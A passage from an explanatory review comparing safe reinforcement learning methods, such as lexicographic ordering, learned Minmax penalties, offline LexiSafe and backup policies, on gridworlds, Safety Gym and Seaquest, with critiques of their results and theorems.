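- In GridNav, the agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The limit was 5. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward at all. LA2C and LPPO earned the most and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.
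- In Intersection, the agent drives through dense traffic, earning 10 points for reaching its destination and incurring a cost of 1 for each collision. The limit was 1. Every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though all of them learned to earn more reward.

The methods had different goals, so it is hard to say which performed best. A constrained method only has to keep the cost within its limit, while an ordered one should reduce it as far as possible. In GridNav, LDQN comes first in the safety-first ranking despite its poor average reward. If every route to the goal passes close enough to an unsafe square that a random move could put the agent there, then strict priority requires the agent to stay away from the goal.

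The Intersection result is more worrying. The strict priority for safety gave no protection because the agents hadn't learned to predict collisions. An agent that can't tell which actions are safer treats them all as tied, then chooses by task reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agents went on to the second objective when the first proved too hard. The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 512 units, so newer methods might do better on the same task.

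Performance was fairly insensitive to the tolerance, changing gradually when Skalse and colleagues varied it in CartSafe from zero to the full size of the best action's value. They also found that learning time in random environments with 256 or 512 states grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

### A learned penalty in 2023

Nangue Tasse and colleagues kept a single reward and let the agent estimate the Minmax penalty during training from the range of its value estimates. Their smallest test was a grid with a goal, a wall and a lava square next to the start. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points at every step. A random move replaced the agent's chosen move in a quarter of its steps.

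The step penalty gives the agent an incentive to enter the lava. If the goal were 15 steps away, reaching it would give $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ points, so without a lava penalty the agent would score higher by ending the run in the lava immediately. The lava penalty must be large enough to outweigh that gain.

They compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 points, averaging over 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes each. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, and large penalties slowed training. The learned penalty balanced safety and training speed well. It also grew when they raised the chance of a random move from 0 to 50%, as the theory predicts, although accidents still became more common because the agent started beside the lava.

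This test favours the method because an agent beside the lava often has the accidents that the method needs to raise the penalty. The method is more likely to fail when harm is rare, as with the courier's shortcut.

The larger test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made a standard task from the Safety Gym benchmark harder by ending the episode at the first collision, with a reward of −1. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and called the result TRPO-Minmax. The baselines were plain TRPO, TRPO with an adjustable penalty (TRPO-Lagrangian), and CPO, which limits the cost at each policy update. They trained each method ten times, with up to 1,000 steps per episode.

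| Method | Treatment of collisions | Collisions after training | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Fixed reward of −1 | Frequent | High |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable penalty, cost limit 0 | Frequent | High |
| CPO | Constrained updates, cost limit 0 | Frequent | High |
| TRPO-Minmax | Learned penalty | Far fewer | Lower |

The three baselines behaved similarly, taking short, risky routes. TRPO-Minmax usually reached the goal by a longer route. Its return was lower partly because the task reward also includes a reward for moving towards the goal.

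The comparison shows that a fixed penalty of −1 was too small and that the two constrained methods didn't compensate for it. Without a baseline that used a larger fixed penalty, it can't establish that learning the penalty works better than choosing a good one by hand.

In the original version of the task, where a collision doesn't end the run, TRPO-Minmax was still the safest method but struggled to earn reward. The robot could receive the penalty repeatedly in this version, and the theorem covers only harm that ends the run. In a simpler environment with one large obstacle, random moves made little difference to its safety or return.

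### Learning from recorded data

The experiments above let the agent have accidents while it learned. *LexiSafe*, from February 2026, avoids this by training only on recorded behaviour. Each update has two phases. The first makes safer actions in the data more likely, and the second does the same for high-reward actions, with a multiplier that penalises safety violations above a set limit. Both phases keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, because its estimates are unreliable for actions that are rare in the data.

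Despite the name, the goal is closer to a threshold ranking than to a safety-first one, because the second phase may raise the cost as long as it stays within the limit, and the results reflect this. The paper tests six methods on twelve simulated robot tasks, with 250 test runs per task for its own method. The table shows averages over all the tasks. The cost limit is 1, and rewards are scaled so that the benchmark's reference minimum and maximum are 0 and 1.

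| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *LexiSafe* | 12 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| LSPC-O (separate models for safety and reward) | 12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| FISOR (hard safety constraints) | 12 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| BC-Safe (imitates only the safe data) | 9 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CPQ (penalises unfamiliar actions) | 7 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| COptiDICE (reweights the data) | 4 | 2.45 | 0.52 |

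The cost for BC-Safe differs from the paper's averages, which are wrong. For example, the paper gives an average cost of 0.14 for the first five tasks, but the five costs average 0.52.

*LexiSafe* had the highest average reward of the three methods that always stayed within the limit, so it does best under a threshold ranking. But FISOR had a lower cost on all twelve tasks, so a strict safety-first ranking would put it above LexiSafe on every task, regardless of reward. LSPC-O had a lower cost than LexiSafe on eleven tasks.

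The paper also gives a theorem on how much data the method needs, which it presents as a guarantee for the final agent. The theorem combines two bounds, one on the cost of the policy after the first phase and one on the reward of the policy after the second. These are different policies, so the theorem doesn't limit the final agent's cost. The bound is also very loose because it grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.6 billion at the experiments' discount of 0.995.

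### An ordering against a weighted sum

In a separate experiment, *LexiSafe* compares an ordering with a single weighted reward in a driving simulator. The ordered agent first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then increased its task reward while both costs stayed within their limits. When the designers ranked speeding above crashes, the agent reduced speeding first. The comparison agent learned from the same data with a single reward, which was the task reward minus the weighted costs of crashes and speeding. The weight on speeding was 1, and the weight on crashes was 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000.

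None of these weights produced a satisfactory agent. Raising the weight on crashes didn't reliably reduce crashes, and the agent trained on weighted rewards never became as safe as the one trained on ordered rewards.

This is consistent with the proof that a large enough penalty is sufficient, because the proof concerns the exact optimum in a finite environment, while this agent had to learn from fixed data and stay close to the recorded behaviour. Very large weights may also have disrupted its learning. The algorithm favours each recorded action according to the exponential of its estimated advantage, so when rewards run into the thousands, a small relative error in that estimate can have an enormous effect. The four failed weights are good evidence that weights are hard to tune in this setting, but not that every weight would fail.

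The two agents also differ in more than the order of training. The ordered agent trains in phases, and in the last phase it maximises a weighted sum, as the competing agent does, but with weights that adjust during training instead of staying fixed. Testing a third agent with adjustable weights but no phases would show whether the order itself matters.

### Penalties and backup policies

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their method, which combines a task policy with a backup policy trained by eventual discounting. The backup policy takes over when the next action is too risky. The aim is again to get the highest reward while keeping the probability of safety at or above a required threshold.

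One baseline in their experiments uses ordinary Q-learning on the task reward minus a fixed penalty for violations. The table compares it with the version of their method that doesn't need a model of the environment. The figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of each of ten training runs.

| Environment | Required safety | Penalty: safety | Penalty: return | Backup: safety | Backup: return |
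|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Media streaming | 96% | 97.5% | −22.3 | 96.1% | −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 99% | 98.5% | 0.41 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| Colour grid, rule 1 | 95% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 99.6% | 0.91 |
| Colour grid, rule 2 | 95% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 99.6% | 0.94 |
| Colour grid 2, rule 1 | 99% | 87.7% | 20.5 | 98.0% | 21.4 |
| Colour grid 2, rule 2 | 99% | 94.9% | 22.7 | 97.8% | 22.0 |
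| Colour grid 2, rule 3 | 99% | 94.7% | 22.4 | 97.9% | 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 88.3% | 0.93 | 89.4% | 0.91 |

In the easier environments, agents trained on a single penalised reward did as well as those with a backup policy, or better. In the first colour grid, they were just as safe and earned more reward. This agrees with the theory, since all these environments are finite and a suitable penalty exists for each. But in the second colour grid, the penalised agent broke the rules in 5% to 12% of runs, compared with about 2% for agents with a backup policy.

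The average safety of Goodall and Belardinelli's method was below the requirement in four of the nine environments, by about one percentage point in three of them and by almost ten in Mini Pacman. Their conclusion that the method reaches the required safety in almost all cases is therefore generous.

Much of the difficulty in Mini Pacman comes from estimation. When the agent knew the transition probabilities exactly, the same method was safe in 99.7% of runs and had a return of 0.995. When it had to estimate them, it was safe in 98.4% of runs, but its return was only 0.06. The version in the table, which estimates the risk of each action directly, had a return of 0.91 but was safe in only 89.4% of runs. The required safety was the same in all three cases, so the theory for a known environment gives little idea of how the learning agents will perform.

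A theorem covers estimated probabilities, but its guarantee requires a great deal of data. The number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows as $(H/\varepsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which harm appears, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 30 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this expression equals 900 million, before multiplying by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

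The penalised agent's performance also depended on how it received the penalty. In the second colour grid, Goodall and Belardinelli added extra costs for moving closer to a violation and negative costs for moving away. In theory, costs of this form cancel out over a run and do not change the optimal policy. In practice, one choice of costs made the agent stop pursuing the task and earn no reward, while another improved both its safety and its return.

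### Larger environments

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested their method on agents that see only pixels and learn a model of the environment with a neural network. In three Safety Gym tasks, an agent with an adjustable penalty earned more reward than one with a backup policy, but its violation rate was 1.6 to 12 times as high, and neither agent came close to zero violations.

In the video game Seaquest, one rule required a submarine to avoid enemies, not run out of oxygen, and pick up a diver before surfacing. The agent with a backup policy scored 3,140 points, compared with 2,440 for an agent with no safety training, and broke the rule slightly less often. But playing well largely requires following this rule anyway, so this is a weak test of what happens when safety and the task conflict.

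The other rule, to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, conflicts more with the score. The violation rates below are per 10,000, with standard errors over five training runs.

| Agent | Score | Violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safety training | 2,440 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| Adjustable penalty | 580 | 1.9 ± 0.9 |
| Backup policy | 2,700 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |

Both safety methods reduced violations by more than 85%, but the agent with the adjustable penalty lost most of its score. Its violation rate is slightly lower than that of the agent with a backup policy, so a strict safety-first ranking based on these averages would put it first, even though it scored more than 2,000 points less. That ranking would depend on a difference smaller than the standard errors, and five runs can't show which agent is safer.
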